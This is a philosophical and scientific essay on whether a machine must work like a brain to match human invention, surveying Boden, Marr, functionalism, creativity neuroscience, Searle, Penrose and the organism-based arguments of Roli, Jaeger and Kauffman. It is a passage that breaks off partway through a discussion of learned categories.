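# Must a machine work like a brain to match human invention?

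## What it would mean for a machine to match human invention

The human brain consists of living cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals, while computers consist of silicon switches and usually run programs not designed to resemble a brain. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much this difference matters for invention. Some hold that a machine must copy the brain's chemistry, or at least its way of computing, to invent as well as people do. Others hold that a quite different algorithm (a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output) would be enough, provided the results are as good.

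The dispute grew out of an older one about whether machines can think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes "weak AI", the claim that machines can act intelligently, from "strong AI", the claim that such acts can be real intelligence. Most of the argument about invention needs only the weaker claim. If a machine designs a better pump, the pump is better whether or not the machine was really thinking. Consciousness matters here only to someone who argues that invention depends on it.

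### What counts as an invention

An invention is something new and valuable that was not obvious beforehand. It may be a device, a proof, a theory or an idea in a game of chess. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) similarly defines creativity, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. "Not obvious" takes the place of "surprising" here, and patent offices apply much the same test. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a program from the early 1980s that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip. The design won a patent, which required it to be more than "obvious to a person skilled in the art".

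Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In one of her examples, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve. The idea is new to the girl, although Shakespeare had it first. Psychologists care more about this kind of novelty, because the girl had to think of the comparison herself whether or not someone else already had. But when a program has absorbed a large library, it can be very hard to establish that an idea was new to the program, so it is safer to check whether the idea is new in history.

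Boden sorts creative ideas into three kinds by how they come about:

- **Combining ideas.** Someone joins familiar ideas that nobody had joined before, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- **Exploring a set of rules.** Someone finds an unvisited possibility inside an existing style or theory. Noughts and crosses has no such possibilities left, but chess has an astronomical number, and a player who finds a strong new plan is exploring.
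- **Changing the rules.** Someone alters the rules themselves, so that ideas become available which the old rules excluded. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms; Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a closed ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

Boden concedes that the border between exploring and changing is blurred, because changing a rule even trivially permits something that was impossible before. She also thought that combining, the easiest of the three for people, was the hardest for machines. A computer can pair up ideas endlessly, but picking out the pairs worth keeping takes a vast store of everyday and cultural knowledge. She wrote this before the arrival of language models, neural networks that absorb a good deal of that knowledge by learning to predict text. Her ranking may no longer hold, but it is still true that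 what is easy for one kind of system may be hard for another.

Many philosophers would object to the definition of invention given above because it concerns only the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out that the word "creative" applies to a person, a process or a product, and the judgements of each can differ. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2025) reports general agreement that an approach is not creative if it rests centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or brute force (mechanically checking every possibility). Much of the disagreement about machines comes from judging different things. Xie (2025) observes in *Human Creativity and AI* that sceptics look at the programmers and the algorithms, while proponents look at the output.

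For this report's purposes, it makes sense to judge invention by the product rather than the process. If a process had to resemble human thinking for its results to count as inventions, the definition would rule out any machine that works differently before anyone had examined one. Judging the product leaves open whether such a machine can invent. The drawback is that a brute-force search that finds a valuable and unobvious molecule counts as having produced an invention, however dull the search was.

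### Same results, same method, same material

Two systems can be alike in what they achieve, in how they achieve it, or in what they are made of. For example, a person and a calculator can get the same answer to a sum, though they work it out differently and are made of different materials.

Suppose a clerk has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The clerk can start at 1, add 2, add 3 and carry on, passing through the subtotals 3, 6, 10 and 15, and after 99 additions will reach 5,050. Another clerk writes the numbers in a row and then writes them again underneath in reverse order, so that 1 stands above 100, 2 above 99, and so on to the end. Every column adds up to 101. There are 100 columns, so the two rows together come to 100 × 101 = 10,100, and a single row is half of that:

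100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050

The two clerks get the same result by different methods, using the same materials (pencil, paper and a brain). A computer can also get 5,050 either by adding term by term or by using the formula. If it adds term by term, it uses the same method as the patient clerk, because moving a method from paper to silicon changes only the material.

Cognitive scientists still use a scheme for this from David Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982). Marr, who studied vision, held that any information-processing device has to be understood at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules we want for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolroom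 rule of adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. In Marr's example, a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, with entirely different hardware. He also mentions a working noughts-and-crosses machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

A machine could match a human inventor at any of Marr's three levels. At the top level it would produce the same results, at the middle level it would use the same method, and at the bottom level it would be made of the same material. The levels are only loosely linked, so a match at one does not guarantee a match at the next.

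In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction for judging theories of the mind. A theory that reproduces only a person's observed inputs and outputs is *weakly equivalent* to the person. A theory that also gives the algorithm the person uses to turn those inputs into outputs is *strongly equivalent*. For strong equivalence, the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* also requires the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations from which the algorithm is built. Systems with the same architecture can still be made of different materials. The size of a calculator's storage registers is part of its architecture, as Pylyshyn remarks, and physically different calculators can have registers of the same size.

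Weak equivalence is close to what matters for invention, but slightly too strict. Unlike a sum, a request for a better pump has many good answers, and two excellent engineers will probably give different ones. So the useful notion is *functional equivalence*, which means that two systems give equally good outputs for the same inputs, however they arrive at them.

Whether two systems are functionally equivalent then depends on the inputs considered. The two clerks are equivalent on the input "add the numbers from 1 to 100", but they may not be on "find a short rule that gives the sum up to any number". Somebody once had to notice that the columns all add up to the same figure, and adding term by term does not involve noticing this. Duede, who uses the same sum, objects that a computer program that runs through the additions gets the answer without recognising any deeper structure in the problem.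 A machine might therefore match people on many tasks and fall short on the one that calls for a new idea, so any claim that a machine has matched human invention needs a stated range of problems.

A machine's results are easier to compare with a person's than its methods are, because nobody can watch an algorithm run in a head. ELIZA, a program written in the 1960s, held conversations that persuaded some people they were talking to a human. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* treats it as a textbook case of weak equivalence, since ELIZA fitted incoming sentences into templates and its author never meant it to understand them.

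To get at the method, psychologists look for side effects of the processing. They ask people to think aloud and record the intermediate steps. They study errors. They also time people, and Pylyshyn describes a well-known experiment of this sort by Saul Sternberg. Sternberg had people memorise a few letters, showed them a single letter and asked them to press one button if it belonged to the set and another if it did not. Each extra letter in the set lengthened the response by a steady amount, which suggests that people check the letters one at a time. If they stopped on finding a match, they would on average check only about half the set when the letter was there and the whole set when it was not, so an extra letter should cost roughly twice as much time in the second case. The cost was the same. People apparently run through the whole set even after they have found the letter, although it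 does not feel like that to them. (Some disagreement about the result persists.)

Marr used failures for the same purpose. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Evidence of this general kind, from experiments on perception, persuaded him that his first theory of depth vision did not describe how the brain works out depth. A final score does not show these differences. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result did not show how their methods compared.

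### Why functionalism demands more than equal results

Functional equivalence is easy to confuse with functionalism, a doctrine in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role, not its material, determines what kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce the belief that something is wrong and the desire to be rid of the pain. In the absence of stronger desires, it also causes wincing or moaning. On this view, a silicon creature with a state that had all those causes and effects would be in pain.

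So functionalists do not insist on the same material, but they do insist on a certain inner organisation, because the role of a mental state includes its relations to other mental states. Their predecessors, the behaviourists, tried to define the mind through behaviour alone, and faced the objection that a skilled actor could produce all the behaviour of pain and feel none. A functionalist can reply that the actor's inner states are not related in the way pain requires. The same standard would separate the two clerks, since one passes through 3, 6 and 10 on the way to the answer and the other through 101 and 10,100. If these intermediate results were thoughts, the clerks would have had different thoughts even though they reached the same answer.

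The more finely one describes the roles, the closer this comes to demanding the same method. Everyday generalisations about pain and belief are coarse, and many algorithms could satisfy them. Some functionalists take the roles from experimental psychology instead, which would presumably rule out more of them. David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, ties the mind to patterns of causal organisation. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, is more permissive. He holds that an input-output architecture comparable to the brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever supports it inside.

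These are theories of what it takes to have a mind. A functionalist can deny that inventing at a human level is enough to give a machine human thoughts, and someone who rejects functionalism can still expect machines to become better inventors than any person.

### Three meanings of "required"

"Invention requires a brain" can mean that no other way to invent is possible, that any other way would take too many resources, or that no other way has yet been found. People who disagree about the sentence often interpret it differently.

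If "must" means that no other way is possible, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, provided the example is as broad as the claim. A machine that finds new chess ideas by an unbrainlike method refutes the claim that only brainlike systems can invent at all, but not the claim that only they can invent across the whole human range. A long record of failed machines proves very little. To support the claim, an argument has to identify something invention depends on and show that other systems cannot have it.

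According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing described a single machine in the 1930s that, given the right program, can carry out any computation that proceeds by exact steps, and in theory every digital computer is equivalent to it apart from speed. So if the brain invents by running an algorithm, a digital computer with enough time and memory can run it too. Those who think invention depends on the brain's chemistry deny that it is an algorithm. Turing's result also does not show that a different method would work, because a computer running the brain's algorithm would still be using the brain's method.

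If the sentence means that no other way is practical, the relevant evidence is how much time, energy, data and money each kind of system uses to reach results of equal quality. For the sum up to a million, the formula still takes a few operations, while adding term by term takes 999,999 additions. At one addition a second, a clerk would need more than eleven days without sleep, but a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The same method can therefore be impractical on one kind of hardware and easy on another. Marr gives a physical reason for one such difference between brains and chips. Nerve fibres can grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain can form connections easily and has vastly more of them than it has nerve cells. Wiring on conventional chips is more or less confined to two dimensions, so it is often better there to do one thing after another. A judgement about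 what is practical therefore applies to a particular technology at a particular price, and may no longer hold when either changes.

If the claim that a machine must work like a brain means only that no other way to match human invention has yet been found, the evidence for it is the historical record so far. For most of history, every known proof and theory came from a human brain, which shows that a brain is enough to produce them but not that one is necessary. A single new case of a machine matching human invention in another way would make the claim false.

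### The four positions

There are four positions on what a machine would need to match human invention. The first is that invention depends on the chemistry of living neurons, so a program running on anything else cannot invent. The second is that only living things can invent, because only an organism that must keep itself alive has needs and purposes of its own for an invention to serve. The third is that a machine can be made of anything as long as it computes as the brain does, in its organisation or its way of learning. The fourth is that any method will do if the results match those of humans.

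## The view that the brain's chemistry is required

Some philosophers and scientists think that a program cannot do what a brain does unless it runs on something with the brain's chemistry, or at least the same physical powers. Most of them wrote about understanding or consciousness rather than invention, so their arguments apply to invention only if it requires one of those. More direct evidence comes from neuroscientists, who have scanned people, given them drugs and passed current through their brains to see what affects their ideas.

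### Brain networks and new ideas

Researchers often use the Alternate Uses Test, which asks for original uses of an everyday object, to measure the ability to produce ideas. Scores on such tests correlate with activity in two sets of brain regions. The default mode network is most active when attention turns inward, such as when people remember or daydream. The executive control network is active when they steer their thinking towards a goal. *Dynamic switching between brain networks predicts creative ability* (2025) combines resting brain scans and test scores from 2,433 people in ten samples. The number of switches between the two networks predicted people's divergent thinking (giving many different answers to an open question) but not their general intelligence. Scores were highest when the networks were balanced and fell on either side of that balance.

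A scan of a resting brain cannot show whether the switching helps produce ideas. Surgeons can test whether a network helps produce them by disturbing it with electric current. Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022), in *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, tested 13 patients who were awake during surgery for brain tumours. The patients first had up to a minute to think of uses for each of five objects, such as a shoe or a paper clip. They then did the same for five other objects while a surgeon stimulated the surface of the brain, aiming inside the default network in nine patients and outside it in four. Under stimulation the patients thought of fewer uses, but the uses were no less original.

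The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Shofty and colleagues found no difference between stimulating inside the network and outside it in the comparison they had planned. They found one only after regrouping the patients by how closely the spot the surgeon had actually reached was linked to the network. Every patient also had the same five objects under stimulation, so harder objects or tiredness may explain some of the fall.

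Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, studied 13 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They stimulated the default mode network in nine of them during the middle third of the session. A program scored each answer's originality from 0 to 2, based on how distant its meaning was from the object. The median score fell from 0.97 to 0.94 during stimulation and recovered afterwards. The variety of the answers did not change.

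In one experiment the current reduced the number of ideas but not their originality, and in the other it reduced originality but not variety. Both groups were small, and 0.03 is a small drop. The default mode network probably contributes to people's ideas, but it is not clear what it contributes. Neither experiment isolates chemistry, because the current disrupts the electrical activity of a whole patch of tissue. The same results could also support the view that a machine needs the brain's organisation, in whatever material.

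### Dopamine and creativity

Research on dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others, is more relevant. Doctors have described patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells, who took up art after starting drugs that restore dopamine activity. Colautti, Magenes and colleagues mention a 55-year-old man who began writing high-quality poetry with no previous experience (*Creative thinking in Parkinson's disease*, 2026). But when they pooled ten studies of divergent thinking, they found no reliable difference between patients on these drugs and healthy people. The patients scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower (d = −0.095, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.308 to 0.118). Perhaps the drugs give some patients a stronger urge to make things without giving them better ideas. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect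 of dopamine, because the disease lowers dopamine activity and the drugs raise it.

In *Openness to experience predicts dopamine effects on divergent thinking*, Käckenmester, Bott and Wacker (2019) avoided that problem by testing 193 healthy men. About half took sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and the rest took a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. The drug had no overall effect on the number of ideas. Among men who took it, those who scored higher on openness to experience (a personality trait that includes interest in new ideas) tended to produce more ideas, with a correlation of 0.30. In the placebo group the correlation was zero. It is unclear whether the men who did best had more dopamine activity or less, because a low dose of sulpiride may increase dopamine release.

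An older and much smaller study, *Thinking Outside a Less Intact Box* (de Manzano, Cervenka and colleagues, 2010), found that people with fewer dopamine D2 receptors in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, did better at divergent thinking. Käckenmester and colleagues note that the sample was only 14 people.

Together, these studies make it likely that dopamine affects how people come up with ideas, in ways that vary from person to person. They do not show that more dopamine means more or better ideas.

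### How much a single neuron computes

Defenders of this view can also point out that artificial neural networks use a very crude copy of a nerve cell. Bishop (2021) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* that most of these networks still rely on a unit derived from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a fixed bias, and fires if the total is at least zero. For example, with inputs 1, 0 and 1, weights 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2, and a bias of −0.3, the total is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the unit fires.

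Real neurons do much more than this. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a detailed computer simulation of one large cell from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They fed it many patterns of input and trained an artificial network to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. The network needed seven layers of units. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, reports a range of five to eight layers for the version of the study published in 2021. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, equates one cell to 600 to 900 simple units.

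Much of this complexity comes from NMDA receptors, which are proteins on the receiving side of a connection between neurons. They open fully only if a chemical messenger has arrived and the membrane around them is already excited, so several inputs close together on one branch of the cell can have far more effect than the same inputs spread out. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023), when the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to predict the cell's output.

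Human neurons may be especially complex. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) measured each neuron's complexity by how poorly an artificial network of a given size predicted its behavior. They used digital models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power of individual brain cells*. The human neurons were clearly harder to predict, mainly because of their larger surface area, their different branching and their NMDA receptors.

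But the number of layers partly reflects the kind of network the researchers chose. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the original network suited the job poorly because it had no memory that faded over time, as a cell's does. They trained a model with such a memory on the same simulated cell. To reach a set level of accuracy, the original network needed about 10 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Their model needed about 53,000, and a version that first grouped neighbouring inputs into branches needed about 8,000.

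The difference matters a great deal when copying a whole brain. Its 86 billion neurons would require 860 quadrillion parameters at 10 million per neuron, or about 690 trillion at 8,000 per neuron. These are rough estimates, since most neurons are not of the type simulated. Either way, the experiments show that copying neurons takes a lot of computing, but not that it is impossible, since an ordinary program predicted the simulated cell in each case. It is also unclear how much of a neuron's computing capacity the brain uses.

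### From how people do it to how it must be done

Even if this evidence were much stronger, and people stopped having good ideas whenever their dopamine or their NMDA receptors failed, it would show only that human brains need these things to invent, not that invention itself requires them. A pendulum clock stops without its pendulum, but a quartz watch has no pendulum and keeps better time. Defenders of this view still have to name something that only chemistry could do for an inventor.

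Dopamine is a good test case because neuroscientists have a fairly precise account of one of its jobs. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning that a signal meant fruit juice. At first the cells fired in a burst when the juice came. After training they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, they briefly fell silent. A formula for *prediction error*, the difference between what a learner gets and what it expected, reproduces this pattern:

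δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. V(now) is the future reward the learner expected from the situation it is leaving, and V(next) is what it expects from the situation it is entering. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that a light comes on, juice worth 1 follows, and there is nothing to expect after that. Let γ be 0.9. On the first occasion the light means nothing to the monkey, so V(light) = 0, and when the juice arrives

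δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1

The learner now raises V(light) by some fraction of the error, say half, to 0.5. The second time, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(light) rises to 0.75. After many repetitions, V(light) is close to 1 and the juice causes almost no error. The light comes on at an unpredictable moment, so it now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

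A program needs two lines for this, one to calculate δ and one to add half of it to V(now). In the program, δ is a number in the computer's memory, and it does the job that a burst of dopamine does in the monkey. Computer scientists developed the rule in the 1980s, before anyone connected it with Schultz's recordings.

The formula leaves out that dopamine also affects movement and motivation, acts differently on different receptors, and changes how readily other cells respond. Some neuroscientists doubt that prediction error is the best description of the bursts. More importantly for invention, δ measures only whether things went better or worse than expected. It does not generate new ideas, and someone working on a new theory may wait years for any reward that could serve as r.

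The example shows that silicon can do one known job of one brain chemical, but not that it could do every job of every brain chemical. John Searle and Roger Penrose both thought they had found something that programs lack.

### Searle on the brain's causal powers

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters to others. The people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

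Searle thought that brains understand because of their causal powers, meaning what their biology physically brings about. He compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis. A detailed simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. One critic suggested that a program might simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could copy the same pattern by opening and closing valves in water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepted that something made of quite different material could understand if it had the same causal powers, and he left it to science to find out which materials have them.

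Many philosophers reply that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man inside it does not. The question of invention does not depend on this dispute, because Searle denied that programs understand, not that they can perform well. His story depends on good performance, since the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's.

The comparison with photosynthesis also works badly for inventions, because much of what inventors produce is information, such as a design, a formula or a plan in chess. Simulating photosynthesis produces no real sugar, but a proof by a simulated mathematician is a real proof that other mathematicians can check.

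Searle's argument applies to invention only with the added premise that good invention requires understanding. Bishop comes close to adding it. He argues that AI systems make mistakes because computation cannot understand anything, and he links this to their failure to carry knowledge from one field to another. His claim is about performance, so tests of performance can count against it, and the Chinese room does not support it.

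### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose did argue that there is something people can do and programs cannot. He set out the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that an algorithm captures everything mathematicians can do to establish truths of arithmetic. It then amounts to a formal system, F, with fixed axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them.
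2. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, an arithmetical statement G that in effect means "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G.
3. Mathematicians can see that F proves only truths, because F consists of their own methods and they have good reason to trust those.
4. They can therefore see that G is true. If F proved G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So F does not prove G, and that is just what G states.
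5. Mathematicians have now established a truth that F cannot prove, although F was supposed to capture everything they can do. The same reasoning works for any other algorithm, so no algorithm captures mathematical insight.
6. Since the brain is a physical object, some physical process in it must be impossible to compute.

Penrose suggested that this process is a quantum effect. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

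Logicians mostly accept Gödel's part of the argument but dispute the claim that mathematicians can see that F proves only truths. If some algorithm does describe human mathematical ability, it may be too long and complicated for anyone to be sure that it never goes wrong. Without that assurance, a mathematician can establish only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made both points. Penrose answered that the algorithm might have grown from simple learning rules that people could inspect. This does not seem to be enough, because someone can know how a system learns without knowing that everything it has learned is true.

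Mathematicians can also be wrong about their own methods. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms he had used to build arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes could assert that G is true, along with a few false statements. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors and that he was concerned with what they can establish in principle, but this ideal mathematician is less like an actual brain than one who makes mistakes.

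Max Tegmark also challenged the physics, calculating in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas neurons work in thousandths of a second. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions.

Even if Penrose were right about the Gödel sentence G, it would matter little to most invention. Nearly all the theorems that mathematicians publish follow from standard axioms, so a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach them. This would take far too long to be practical, but it shows that a computer can in principle find these proofs and that the difficulty is searching efficiently. AI systems that prove new theorems are evidence that programs can search far more efficiently than by listing every proof. Designing a better pump depends even less on Gödel sentences.

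### Thagard on energy

Paul Thagard, a philosopher of cognitive science, based his argument on energy in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). Real information processing takes energy. The amount needed and the way a system gets it depend on what the system is made of. Thagard concluded that information processing, and therefore thinking, depends on the material that does it.

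His premises are hard to deny. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A rack of computers drawing 100 kilowatts uses as much energy in an hour as a brain uses in about seven months. Speed also depends on material and design. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith (2002) imagines two machines that compute the same function, telling friend from foe. One takes less than a second and the other takes nearly ten minutes, by which time a foe may have attacked, so only the first would be useful as a guard.

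The conclusion is ambiguous, however. Every computation depends on some material, but not necessarily on the brain's chemistry. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) treats the energy use of computing in the same way for cells and chips. Two systems can also produce equally good results while using different amounts of energy. An inventor usually has more time than a guard, and a company may be happy to pay a large electricity bill for a valuable drug. Thagard's argument is a better reason to expect that machine invention will be expensive, or that brains will be better wherever power is scarce. It would show that the brain's chemistry is required in practice only if every alternative were unaffordable.

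### Replacing the neurons one by one

The best-known argument that invention does not require the brain's chemistry is a thought experiment. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one version in *Mind Children* (1988), and David Chalmers developed another in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in an engineer's brain with an electronic device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so the engineer produces the same designs. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. If no single replacement changes the engineer's designs, the engineer with a wholly electronic brain is as inventive as before.

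Chalmers argued that if consciousness faded during the operation, the engineer would go on sincerely reporting vivid colours while experiencing hardly any, which he found implausible. The argument about invention is simpler because it does not depend on what the engineer experiences. But the electronic brain keeps the organisation of the old one, so the argument, like Turing's result about universal machines, does not show that a different method would work.

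In *The Cyborg Myth*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2026) objects that the experiment presupposes what it is meant to show, that a neuron has a fixed, definite function that a device could copy. He argues that living cells, unlike the planks of a ship, have no such function. A neuron sends electrical pulses, but it also responds to hormones and other chemicals and interacts with other kinds of cells, and its behavior depends on its history. Jaeger thinks that nobody could list everything a cell might do, even in principle, because it constantly rebuilds itself, so nobody could know that a replacement was equivalent. He adds that surgeons cannot switch a living brain off while they change its parts, and that something essential might be lost at one particular swap.

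Jaeger is right that the thought experiment does not show that such a device is possible. The research on single neurons does not show this either, because the artificial networks learned to predict the behavior of simulated cells over short periods, and a living cell might do things that the simulation left out. His objection is therefore strong against anyone who claims to know that an exact copy would work.

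The objection is much weaker as an argument that machines cannot invent. Functional equivalence requires equally good designs, which is a far looser standard than matching everything that each cell might do. No two engineers have the same neurons, and each engineer's neurons change from year to year, yet many of them design good pumps. To extend the objection to invention, Jaeger would have to show that good ideas come from the behaviour nobody can specify. He also thinks a chemistry very different from ours might support a mind, provided that it allowed the system to build and maintain itself.

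### What the view predicts

If invention requires the brain's chemistry, then programs on ordinary chips should fail at some kind of invention that people manage, and more computing power or better training should not help. This is a fair test only if someone who holds the view names the kind of invention in advance. Penrose came closest to doing so by singling out mathematical insight. Bishop's version implies that programs will struggle wherever an invention depends on applying an idea from one field to another.

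If this view is right, machines should also get better at inventing as they take on more of the brain's chemistry. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggests that the research on human neurons could inspire AI systems built from more powerful units. If such systems were more inventive than conventional ones of equal cost, this would show the details of neurons are useful. To show that chemistry itself is necessary, the improvement would have to disappear whenever engineers reproduced those details in software.

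Thagard's argument implies that machines and brains would differ in energy use, so it could be right even if machines invented as well as people do. Searle's argument doesn't imply any difference in the inventions. A computer that matched people at every kind of invention would refute Penrose, but Searle could still say that it understood none of what it had invented.

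## The view that only living things can invent

The most direct argument that machines cannot invent comes from *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman. Jaeger also objected to the thought experiment about replacing neurons. All three think intelligence requires a living thing, because only living things have needs, but they don't think it requires any particular chemistry. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, but the ability they think machines lack is finding new uses for things, which is a large part of inventing.

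### New uses for old things

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word *affordance* in the 1960s to mean what an organism's surroundings offer it, whether good or bad. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. An affordance depends on the organism as well as the object, since a step that a child can climb may be too high for a beetle.

Inventors often notice an affordance that everyone else has missed. Roli and colleagues are especially interested in *jury-rigging*, or improvising a solution from whatever is at hand. For example, someone might stop a leak in a ceiling by wrapping a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffing it into the hole and securing it with duct tape. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. Nobody can deduce one of these uses from another,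 because they depend on different properties of the block, such as its weight or the hardness of its corners.

On this view, organisms can find such uses because they maintain themselves. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains this with a single cell. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in the right chemical conditions. The membrane, which is made of these proteins and fats, maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. If this process stops, the cell dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin therefore has a goal, although it need not be conscious of it. A program has nothing comparable at stake, because it can sit on a disk for ten years and then run exactly as before.

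### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. An algorithm works within a fixed set of categories, so it finds only what it can deduce from them or assemble out of them.
3. Finding a new use requires goals that matter to the finder.
4. Only organisms have such goals.

Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms cannot jury-rig, even when they control a robot. Their premises form two separate arguments. Premises 1 and 2 imply that an algorithm's categories are too narrow, and premises 3 and 4 imply that it lacks the needs that jury-rigging requires. Either argument would be enough to rule out jury-rigging by machines, so a critic has to answer both.

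### Producing a use that nobody listed

Under Premise 1, nobody can know all of an object's uses beforehand, though the number of uses may be finite. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), an earlier statement of the argument, adds that uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the *frame problem*, which is working out which of countless facts matter in a given situation.

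However, a program can print a description of a use without having a list of uses. It can print every string of letters and spaces, starting with the 27 strings of one character, then the 729 strings of two characters, and so on. Every English sentence that needs only those characters will eventually appear, including "crack a coconut on it" and sentences about tools that do not exist yet. The strings also have an order, by length and then alphabetically, but that order is not useful.

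This is a hopeless way to invent anything. There are about 10³⁰ strings as long as "crack a coconut on it", and at a billion a second the program would need about 36 trillion years to print them. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, and most of the rest would be false or useless. So premise 1 is true, because nobody has a list of all the good uses and nothing else. But a program can still produce a new use. The difficulty is recognising the good ones without reading all the other strings. Language models make this far easier because most of what they produce makes sense, which is why researchers can give them the Alternate Uses Test.

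Roli and colleagues illustrate well how hard it is to recognize what is useful. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. They ask how the robot would know that these properties matter and that being able to push the block to the left does not. If opening the coconut takes several steps, the robot has no sign of progress until the nut cracks.

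The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the task takes five steps and the robot can make 100 different moves at each. If it learns only at the end whether it succeeded, it may have to try all 10 billion (100⁵) sequences. If it learned after each step whether the move was right, it would need at most 500 attempts.

People would also fail without any clues, but they have general knowledge, such as that hard corners break brittle shells. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the block's new use, breaking coconuts, from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and coconuts are breakable. They do not count this as discovery, because the use was already implicit in the facts. By that standard, a person who reasoned the same way would not have discovered anything either. Many inventions combine facts that people already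 knew, and combining familiar ideas is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

### Whether learned categories are fixed in advance

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but only those their makers allowed for. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join the bricks or cut them up however they like, and then nobody can list all the possible parts.

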